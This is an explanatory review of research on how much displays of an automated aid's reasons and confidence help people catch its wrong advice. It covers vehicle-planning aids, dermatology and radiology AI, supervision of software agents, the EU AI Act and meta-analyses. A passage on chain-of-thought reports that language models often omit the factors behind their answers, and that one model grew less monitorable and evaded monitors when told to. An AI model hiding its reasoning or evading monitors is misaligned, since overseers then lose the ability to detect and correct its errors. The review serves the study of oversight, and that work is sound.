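| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Showing the full working raised acceptance of correct advice by four to six percentage points and left acceptance of wrong advice almost unchanged, so it reduced disuse without adding misuse. Students also made decisions faster with the full working, found the task slightly easier and trusted the aid more, averaged over those who saw the aid's confidence and those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these averages.

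The full working seems to have made students only modestly more accurate than they were without the aid. The rates in the table imply that they chose the right vehicle in about 82% to 83% of missions with the weights-only display and 86% to 87% with the full working. In 20 practice missions without the aid, they were right about 83% of the time. The weights-only display, which explained almost nothing, seems to have made them faster, from about 14 seconds to 12, but no more accurate. These comparisons with unaided performance are rough, because the practice missions came first and there were only 20 of them.

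The students did pay attention to the aid's confidence. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its correct advice and 36% of its wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, those figures fell to 87% and 26%, and correct decisions took 12 seconds instead of 10.3. They became more cautious about all its advice, so they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice.

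### Why "somewhat confident" was little help

Seeing the icing aid's confidence change had helped pilots, who would usually be right if they rejected every diagnosis marked 25%. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that rejecting all the less confident advice would not work with their aid, because even that advice was right more than half the time.

A student could still have gained a little from the two labels. Suppose she is right 83% of the time on her own, whichever label the aid shows. If she knows only that the aid is right 75% of the time, she should keep her own answer whenever they disagree, and she will be right in 83 missions out of 100. With the labels, she should follow the aid in the 50 missions where it is highly confident, which gives her 45 right answers, and use her own judgment in the other 50, which gives her about 41 or 42. At best, then, the labels would raise her total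 to about 86 or 87, a gain of only three or four missions, and she would have to accept all five of the aid's wrong high-confidence recommendations to get it.

The actual students also checked the highly confident advice. They were right in about 88% of those missions, slightly less than the 90% they would have achieved by accepting all of it.

Tatasciore and colleagues had also hoped that people would combine the two kinds of information, looking closely when the aid's confidence was low and using the full working to find what was wrong. They found no sign of this. Lower confidence made the students more reluctant to accept the aid's advice by about the same amount with either display.

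### When a reason exposes an error

In principle, a supervisor can use the planner's reasons to find an error in a particular recommendation, which she can't do with a confidence figure alone. When the planner is "somewhat confident", four in ten such recommendations are wrong, but she can't tell whether this is one of them. If the rain symbol is missing from the reasons, she can see that this particular calculation is wrong and how much to correct it. To do this, she needs independent information to compare the reasons with, such as the symbols on the map or her commander's messages.

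Evidence is mixed on whether showing the planner's reasons helps people catch its wrong recommendations. Reasons helped people catch many more of them in the first RoboLeader experiment, but not in the two vehicle-selection experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on managing several uncrewed vehicles in which greater transparency led people to accept more wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from good advice. In their own work, they found that reasons improved the use of advice more than a statement of confidence did, but the improvement came from accepting good advice.

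Differences between the tasks might explain this. A convoy supervisor could reject a detour as soon as she recognised that its reason was out of date. In the vehicle task, a participant had to find the error, correct it and then work out whether the other vehicle was now better. Both research teams deliberately included harmless errors so that people could not reject a recommendation just because a figure was wrong. The full-working display also drew a green outline around whichever vehicle the aid had scored better on each quantity, whether or not the score was right, so someone in a hurry could rely on the outlines without comparing the symbols with the map. The faster decisions are consistent with this, though they could equally mean that the graphs made checking easier.

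Other features of the vehicle task made showing the planner's reasoning more likely to help. Every mistake the aid could make appeared on the full-working display as a missing symbol or a wrong number, and the correct information was always elsewhere on the screen. Real planners can also fail because no sensor has detected a hazard, and then the map and the displayed reasoning would both be wrong. In that case, a confidence figure that fell whenever a sensor was working poorly might be more useful, provided the software could recognise the problem.

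The experiment was also less sensitive to the effect of showing confidence than to the effect of showing reasons. Every student used both the weights-only and the full-working display, so differences between students did not affect that comparison. They could affect the comparison for confidence, because only some students saw the aid's confidence. Judging from the spread of the results, showing it could have lowered acceptance of wrong advice by up to about six percentage points or raised it by up to about eight. The experiment also used only two confidence labels, which were equally common and perfectly accurate. A low-confidence warning might attract more attention if it were rare.

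The time available may matter most. The students had one task and used less than half of their 25 seconds, so they could usually examine the vehicles for themselves. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in experiments where people had a second task, they did benefit from graded alarms, which signal how likely a problem is. A supervisor with three seconds between camera feeds has time to read two words and put off a decision that isn't urgent, but not to compare six bars with a map.

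## Learned models and AI agents: explanations, confidence and reasoning traces

A missing rain symbol could reveal the vehicle planner's mistake because its programmers had written a rule for rain and could represent it with a symbol. A learned model has no short list of rules to display. Its developers supply many examples with correct answers, and a training program adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match those answers. A model that identifies skin diseases puts the colour values of a photograph through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a score for each disease. An engineer can read every weight, but no single weight represents "irregular border", and a list of them all would not help a doctor decide whether to believe the diagnosis.

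### What a display can show instead

Designers usually show evidence about one output at a time. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses a late layer of the network, which consists of many small grids of numbers. Each grid tends to respond to some visual pattern, and each number in it corresponds to a region of the photograph. The method takes four steps:

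1. Calculate how much the score for the predicted disease would change if each number in a grid rose slightly.
2. Average those changes over the grid to get the grid's importance.
3. Multiply each grid by its importance, add the grids together and set any negative totals to zero.
4. Stretch the result over the photograph as a colour overlay.

A doctor has good reason to doubt a model's diagnosis if the heat map highlights a ruler beside the mole. She learns less if it highlights the mole itself, because the map doesn't show which feature of the mole mattered or why.

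Another display shows similar past cases. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a program retrieves the stored photographs whose lists are closest to the new photograph's. Suppose the ten closest photographs show seven harmless moles and three melanomas, and the model predicts melanoma. A display that retrieves only cases with the predicted diagnosis would show the three melanomas and hide the seven harmless moles, which are the best evidence against the prediction.

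A display can also show the model's confidence, which may be badly calibrated, or a written explanation. Sometimes a separate language model writes the explanation after the first model has made its prediction. Such an explanation may describe real features of the photograph, but it is a justification of the prediction rather than a record of how the first model reached it.

### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

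A model's accuracy on its training data may not carry over to a new camera, hospital or type of patient. An out-of-distribution warning alerts the user that an input differs from the training data. One simple version measures the distance between the list of numbers representing a new photograph and the closest lists from training, and warns the user if that distance is unusually large. These warnings are a form of context reliability.

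A high confidence score can hide the fact that a case is outside the model's training data. Many models divide 100% among the diseases they were trained on, so they give a photograph of any other disease one of those labels, possibly with 95% confidence.

Too many warnings can cancel the benefit, as needless takeovers could in the harbour example. If warnings also appear on many familiar photographs, a doctor may reject advice that is better than her own judgment.

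The warning also depends on what the network learned to distinguish. A harmless change in lighting may trigger it, while a small change in the skin that matters may not. A model can be wrong even about a photograph that closely resembles its training data, so the lack of a warning is not evidence that the answer is right.

### Skin images with right and wrong advice

Earlier studies gave reasons to doubt that explanations expose errors. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which 457 hospital clinicians used AI to diagnose patients with respiratory failure, and half of the clinicians saw explanations of the AI's decisions. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), biased AI with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. *Co-Defining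 Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) traces such failures to people using quick rules of thumb instead of analysing the explanation.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays of an AI's predictions. The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Each participant was randomly assigned one display, which showed the prediction with its confidence, a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. The similar images all had the predicted diagnosis.

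| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction and confidence | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, these changes also measure how often people accepted the AI's advice. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice by 13.4 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 21.1. Across the four displays, the more a display increased acceptance of correct advice, the more it increased acceptance of wrong advice. Written explanations performed better overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the bare prediction would be the better display when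 the model's accuracy was below about 58%.

The differences between displays in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that wrong advice did more harm when it came with a written explanation than when it was a bare prediction (p = 0.035). Xu and colleagues found that the explanations seldom invented features but often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. A layperson who reads that one half of a mole doesn't match the other can usually find some asymmetry.

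Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease from a photograph without a list of options. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But the physicians' first diagnosis, made without help, was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have scored the same. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did in the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

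*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT) reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Zewe also describes a proposal to have users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the experiment, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy, although people who saw the AI's answer first did worse when it was wrong.

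Experts who resist an AI's wrong advice can also reject its correct advice, which is a form of disuse. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own answer in 86% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

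### Reasons that a doctor can check

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

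However, GPT-4 generated separate answers for each format. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it explained its answer step by step and in 15 when it did not. If radiologists had just copied the answers, that one case would account for five of the 7.2 points. The difference from the plainer format was also no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers allowed for differences in radiologists' experience and skills. The experiment is good evidence that the answers and explanations together helped radiologists, but weaker evidence that reading the steps helped them find errors.

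Citations are easier to check than a chain of reasoning, since a doctor can compare the source with the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

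| | No source judged supportive | At least one source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians had good reason to use the citations as a cue. The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations found a supportive source, and on 66% of the others. But physicians tended to be swayed by wrong answers that came with an apparently supportive source. There were few such cases, and nobody randomly assigned good or bad citations. Physicians may have rated the source generously and changed their minds because the wrong answer seemed plausible for other reasons.

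The table also shows why resisting wrong advice can't be the only aim. In these 219 disagreements, physicians finished with the right answer 141 times. Always following the AI would have given them 171 right answers and 48 wrong ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked where people looked as they considered suggested changes to a shift plan. Explanations drew their eyes away from the plan, and people seem to have read the explanations instead of checking it. The number of suggestions they accepted did not change significantly.

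### What the supervisor of a software agent can see

Diagnosis produces one answer to judge. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a browser or a command line, produces hundreds of actions. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move an online shop's payment code to a new software library. The work takes three hours, and the agent makes one serious mistake: the new library expects refunds in cents, but the agent's code sends dollars. A customer owed $40 would receive 40 cents. The engineer has several places to look:

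- The plan has a step called "Update refund code". It is correct and doesn't mention units.
- The action log lists every file the agent read or changed and every command it ran. The faulty line is there, among several hundred entries.
- Permission requests appear before risky actions, such as installing the library or changing the live system. Each request may be reasonable even though the code is wrong.
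- Test results show that all 60 tests passed. If the agent wrote the refund test under the same assumption about units, the test confirms the mistake.
- The written reasoning may include "refund amounts are in dollars", which would give the mistake away, or may pass over the units entirely.

The most useful evidence comes from something the agent did not produce, such as a test written by the library's developers or a trial refund in a practice account. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had no such independent source.

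Better displays can make failed commands easy to find. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. One user wanted a comparison turned into a web page and found that the agent had done the research but not built the page. He followed the failing branch and found three errors, including a command whose argument list was too long, and saw that the agent needed permission to save files. This is one illustrative case, and it is easier than the refund case because a failed command leaves an error message, unlike a mistaken assumption.

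### Do people find the errors?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser and runs code. The interface shows an editable plan, a log of actions with screenshots, and approval requests before irreversible steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

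In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed. On another task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the log.

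The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect task difficulty. But participants' comments suggest that several accepted a wrong answer because the steps in the flowchart looked reasonable, as they would in a flowchart of the refund job.

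Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into the full log and tested it against the original interface. Each participant judged two correct and two incorrect answers with each version. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original interface | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
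| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign helped people work a little faster and prevented two needless rejections, but they caught no more errors and were more confident in their judgments when they missed one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements were the cause. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

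With 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Participants could also use a browser and often did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in ordinary life, so real users might catch fewer errors than the participants did.

The limited evidence on software work is consistent with this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers described making spot checks and rough judgments rather than full reviews, and a study in which four engineers became less engaged as a task went on. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising the record around the user's "mandate", meaning what she expects of the task and how the agent should do it. For the payment job, the display could list each assumption the agent added, including the units for refunds,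 with the evidence for it. This list resembles the checklist and would probably give the same false reassurance if the agent checked its own work.

### Why written reasoning can be incomplete

Many agents write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. The model generates this text, which is not a record of its computation even though it looks like ideal information about the process. A language model generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, it passes a large set of numbers through many layers, and only the chosen token appears in the text. A factor can therefore affect the result inside those layers without being written down. For example, a model might choose a software library because it was common in the training data, then write a sensible paragraph that justifies the choice by the library's speed.

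Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

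Those models are now old, and the questions were a severe test, because a model can follow a hint without any intermediate steps. Moving a payment system takes many steps, and a model that has to track them in writing will show more of its work. Even so, the result means that a supervisor can treat a stated bad reason as evidence of a problem, but can't take reassurance from its absence.

Safety researchers often need reasoning only to be *monitorable*, meaning that a person or program reading it can detect misbehaviour. This is a weaker requirement than full faithfulness. A 2025 paper, co-written by OpenAI researchers according to Gizmodo, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

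OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, it did so in some tests. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

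OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors. In its evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. A model can behave better while its reasoning becomes less informative, but the failures that remain may then be harder for a supervisor to see. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

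Changes in model design could make reasoning harder to follow. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which passes data through some of the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared other companies might follow Astra's example and extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

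### One person and many agents

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave agents running while they did other things. When they returned, they found the long logs tiring to review, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point where something happened.

The times in the third study give a rough estimate of how much one person can check. At 221 seconds per answer, a person who did nothing else could check about 16 answers an hour. Suppose she has 40 agents, each finishing one task an hour, and four of the 40 results are wrong. If she picks 16 at random and catches errors at the rate participants did, 13 in 24, she will find about one of the four. If the display could put all four wrong results among the 16 she checks, she would find about two. She would still miss the others because she might not recognise an error even after opening the right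 log.

Sorting results requires a signal that a result is doubtful, such as low confidence, a failed test, or an action outside the agent's instructions. Agreement between agents is a weak signal of correctness if they all run on the same model, since they may share a misunderstanding. Another program can read the records before the supervisor does. OpenAI has added this kind of monitoring to all tool use in the public release of Astra. A monitor that relies on written reasoning becomes less useful as that reasoning becomes less informative.

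Permission requests don't scale well either. If each of the 40 agents asked for approval six times an hour, the supervisor would have 15 seconds for each request and no time for anything else. She can reduce the number of requests by giving each agent a practice copy of the system and requiring approval only for changes to the real one. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that use computers. The choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them. Restricting what the agents can do may therefore help the supervisor more than a better view of their activity.

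### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires some of this information for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. A general coding agent is not high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the measures for human oversight, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks. Where relevant, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people, the data the system needs and any means it has of explaining its output. Much of this is context information of the kind Lee and See recommended, but a provider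 can put it in a manual. The Act does not require a display that shows when one of the listed circumstances has arisen.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much;
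- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) argue that an overseer needs both knowledge of the system and the power to change what it does. A stop button is little use to the engineer who hasn't noticed the refund error. Neither article sets a minimum rate at which overseers must detect errors, so a provider could supply explanations, confidence figures and an override without showing that people reject more wrong advice.

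These duties were due to apply to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, a year later. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month.

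## What pooled experiments show

Each of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies of AI agents had only 12 participants, and the test of conflict advice for air traffic controllers had 16. Experiments that small can easily miss a useful effect or exaggerate one. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining the results of many experiments. Because some results are in seconds and others are percentages or questionnaire scores, the analyst first converts each one to an effect size. This is commonly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If people with an ordinary display get 80% of decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of ten points, a display with a large effect would raise that average to 88%.

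### Two meta-analyses

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled experiments covering both normal operation and automation failures in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. According to the summary by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), greater transparency made people working with automation more accurate (a large effect) and faster (a medium effect). It also increased their situation awareness and their dependence on the automation. Tatasciore and colleagues cite the meta-analysis among the evidence that transparency can improve the use of automation without slowing decisions or increasing workload.

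The size of the gain in accuracy is unclear. Pharmer and colleagues call it large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion, where they call the effect on compliance (following the aid's advice) medium to large. In the example above, a small to medium effect would raise accuracy to between 82% and 85% instead of 88%. If compliance did rise more than accuracy, people may have accepted more wrong advice as well as correct advice, as they did with the invented display A. The summary also combines normal operation with failures, so average accuracy could rise even if a display helped in many normal trials but did harm in a few failures.

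Rajabiyazdi was more cautious in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. In one of several meta-analyses, she pooled ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves it on average across comparable studies. Transparency may still have a benefit. If the plausible range for the average effect ran from −0.1 to 0.7, for example, it would include both no effect and a medium one. The two meta-analyses may therefore be compatible, but a designer can't count on the large benefit.

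### Reviews without an average

In 2020, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft published a narrative review, which describes results without averaging them. It covered two models of transparency, including the SAT model, and five experiments. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the review found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, and possible evidence that it improves situation awareness. The review also found a possible increase in mental workload, which one study had inferred from pupil size. More transparency did not consistently lead to better performance.

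In the same year, Rajabiyazdi and Greg Jamieson reviewed four models and five experiments, two of which were also in the other review. They judged the efforts to validate the models to be incomplete or inconclusive. Researchers had interpreted the SAT model in different ways, so the information shown at a given level could vary between experiments.

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments in safety-critical fields published between 2000 and the start of 2021. From 1,575 papers, they selected 17 studies that compared degrees of transparency and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Greater transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals, but there was no clear pattern when they only monitored it.

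The 17 papers reported their statistics too unevenly for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an average, so the team instead recorded whether each study found an improvement, no effect or a decline. This tally gives a study with ten participants the same weight as one with 176, the smallest and largest samples in the review. Several small studies may each count as "no effect" even though their combined data would show a clear benefit.

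The search terms, which included "transparency" and related words such as "observability", also affected the result. The oldest study that qualified was from 2014, so McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment and Seppelt and Lee's cruise control experiment, both published years earlier, are missing. *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006) is missing too. In this dissertation, people managed a simulated city with advice from an aid. Some saw the aid's algorithm as text and others as a diagram, and either form affected their trust. The reviewers also excluded work that was not peer reviewed, which may have left out some null results, since these are harder to publish.

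Even a clear gain in situation awareness would be only indirect evidence of better decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. How researchers measure awareness can also affect the result. In one study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, transparency improved scores on SAGAT, which asks people factual questions about the situation, but not on SART, in which people rate their own awareness.

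### What counts as transparency

According to Pharmer and colleagues, Sargent and colleagues identified forms of transparency including showing the raw data behind the advice, showing the aid's confidence, and explaining its algorithm in instructions. In other experiments, displays show the aid's reasons or forecasts. These kinds of information have different uses. A controller can use raw data to spot a faulty sensor, but she can learn from a confidence figure only that the advice deserves a closer look.

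Averaging results across different kinds of display can mislead. Suppose six experiments find that showing reasons raises accuracy by eight percentage points, and four find that showing confidence figures lowers it by two. The average is a gain of four points, which neither display produces. If ten more experiments on confidence figures find the same two-point drop, the average gain falls to one point, although neither display's effect has changed.

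It is also hard to isolate the effect of one kind of information within a single experiment. In all 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, the more transparent displays added information to the less transparent ones. Such an experiment can show what a forecast adds to a display that already gives the system's reasons, but not what the forecast would do alone. *Deciphering automation transparency* reports that earlier experiments had also combined the extra information with a recommendation, which may itself encourage people to defer to the aid. The study therefore tested the two separately, since operators might do better with the information alone.

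An average also gives extra weight to any task that researchers use repeatedly. The vehicle-selection task and the research group behind it have produced many of the recent results:

- *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested feedback that told people to slow down and check the display when their trust was inappropriate. The feedback did not make their use of automation more accurate.
- Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let operators choose how much information to see. They were no more accurate than operators with a fixed setting.
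- *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle. They used automation less accurately when they had less time, and transparency did not offset this.

In all three, greater transparency itself helped people use automation more accurately. This is good evidence that the benefit is repeatable in this line of research, but weaker evidence that it would hold on a ship's bridge or in a nuclear control room.

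### Advice on avoiding a collision

Pharmer and colleagues studied instructions and confidence figures in separate experiments. Psychology students used their own computers to steer a simulated ship and avoid another ship. Sixteen seconds into each scenario, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to choose between turning 15 or 30 degrees to either side and going straight. Afterwards, the student saw a score based on how far apart the ships had passed, how closely she had kept to her course, and whether she had followed the collision rules, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship.

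Caskade gave each turn a penalty between 0 and 1 on each of these three measures and recommended the turn with the lower total. Suppose a right turn would bring the ships close together and cause some delay, for penalties of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, a total of 1.4. A left turn would be safer and quicker but would break the rule, for penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, a total of 1.3, so Caskade would recommend turning left. In an earlier study, in which the algorithm did not account for the rule, people had been reluctant to follow advice that broke it.

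In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade took the rule into account. They followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn, compared with 66% in the earlier study. Acceptance of correct advice to turn left reportedly rose from 48% to 61%. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%. These are improvements, but the students still accepted wrong advice almost as often as correct advice.

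This is weak evidence that the explanation helped. The comparison is between different groups of people in different studies, and the algorithm changed along with the instructions. Students may have followed Caskade more because its advice now fitted the rule more often. Pharmer and colleagues also give two figures for how often people in the earlier study followed advice to turn left, 48% and 63%. If 63% is the right comparison, there was no increase. They first report that the ships passed at safer distances than in the earlier study, but later report that the distances were equivalent.

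The second experiment was a better test because it included its own comparison group. Half of its 56 students saw Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation, and half did not. In harder scenarios, where it was difficult to tell which turn would be safer, Caskade was wrong more often and its confidence was lower.

| Recommendations to turn | Hard scenarios | Moderate scenarios | Easy scenarios |
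|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Confidence shown | 65–69% | 70–74% | 75–80% |
| Correct | 7 (58%) | 8 (73%) | 9 (100%) |
| Followed (both groups) | 64% | 73% | 81% |

Students who saw the confidence figure followed 76% of the correct recommendations to turn and 61% of the wrong ones. Those who didn't see it followed 75% and 51%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how far apart the ships passed. The result for wrong advice is very imprecise. Judging from the published standard errors, showing the figure could have lowered acceptance of wrong advice by about eight percentage points or raised it by about 26.

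One reason for the null result may be that the confidence figure varied by only 15 points, while the share of correct recommendations varied by 42. A student who took the figure literally would have trusted Caskade too little in easy scenarios and too much in hard ones. Even the recommendations with the lowest confidence figures were right more often than not, as was also true of the vehicle aid.

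Students may also have learned from their scores which scenarios were hard, since they followed Caskade less in those scenarios. Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to rely on it more when the problem was harder. The researchers suggest that Caskade's errors reduced trust, which in turn reduced compliance. But they measured trust only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show whether trust fell before compliance did.

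Pharmer and colleagues say the null result contradicts what they expected from Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis. But with 28 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a medium benefit. The published test statistic for overall compliance corresponds to an effect size of about 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. Tatasciore and colleagues' larger vehicle experiment also found no overall benefit from showing confidence, although showing the full working helped. The two experiments suggest that confidence figures often help less than other forms of transparency, a difference that a single pooled average would hide.

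### Wrong advice, professionals and rare failures

Experimenters can measure misuse most directly by having people accept or reject proposals, some of which are wrong. People did this in six of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. Three of the six found that transparency helped people both use correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and one found no effect. In another six studies, people only monitored the automation and had nothing to decide.

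None of the 17 studies reported less accurate decisions with more transparency. Harm is still possible, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite an example from an experiment by Bhaskara and others on managing several vehicles.

Other measures can give the wrong impression of how well people rely on automation. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, Caskade sometimes correctly advised staying on course. Students who turned anyway passed the other ship at about twice the distance of those who followed the advice. An experimenter who recorded only distance would have counted these needless turns as safer.

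Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how much people depend on automation. In the Caskade experiments, trust ratings accounted for 20% to 45% of the variation in how often people followed the aid. A meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which Pharmer and colleagues cite, found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changes in the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence.

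Few of the studies tested professionals. Twelve of the 17 used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local volunteers. Four used experts, but these were car drivers in two studies, nuclear operators in one and airline pilots in one. Van de Merwe and colleagues have since tested navigators, but the navigators did not have to catch wrong plans.

Failures are much more common in experiments than in most working systems. An eighth of Caskade's recommendations to turn were wrong in the first experiment and a quarter in the second, and RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time. Researchers need frequent errors to have enough to measure. If an aid failed once in 1,000 recommendations, 56 people who each completed 40 scenarios would see only about two failures between them. But people who see an error every few minutes have good reason to keep reading explanations, and they might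 stop after a month without an error.

An experimenter could instead have the automation work perfectly until it fails once, near the end. Each participant would provide only one result, whether they caught the failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% in the share who caught it, the experimenter would need about 97 people per display. The total of 194 is more than in any study in the review, and few researchers could recruit that many licensed operators. Several laboratories could share the work by using the same displays and the same failure, then pool their results without mixing different kinds of transparency.
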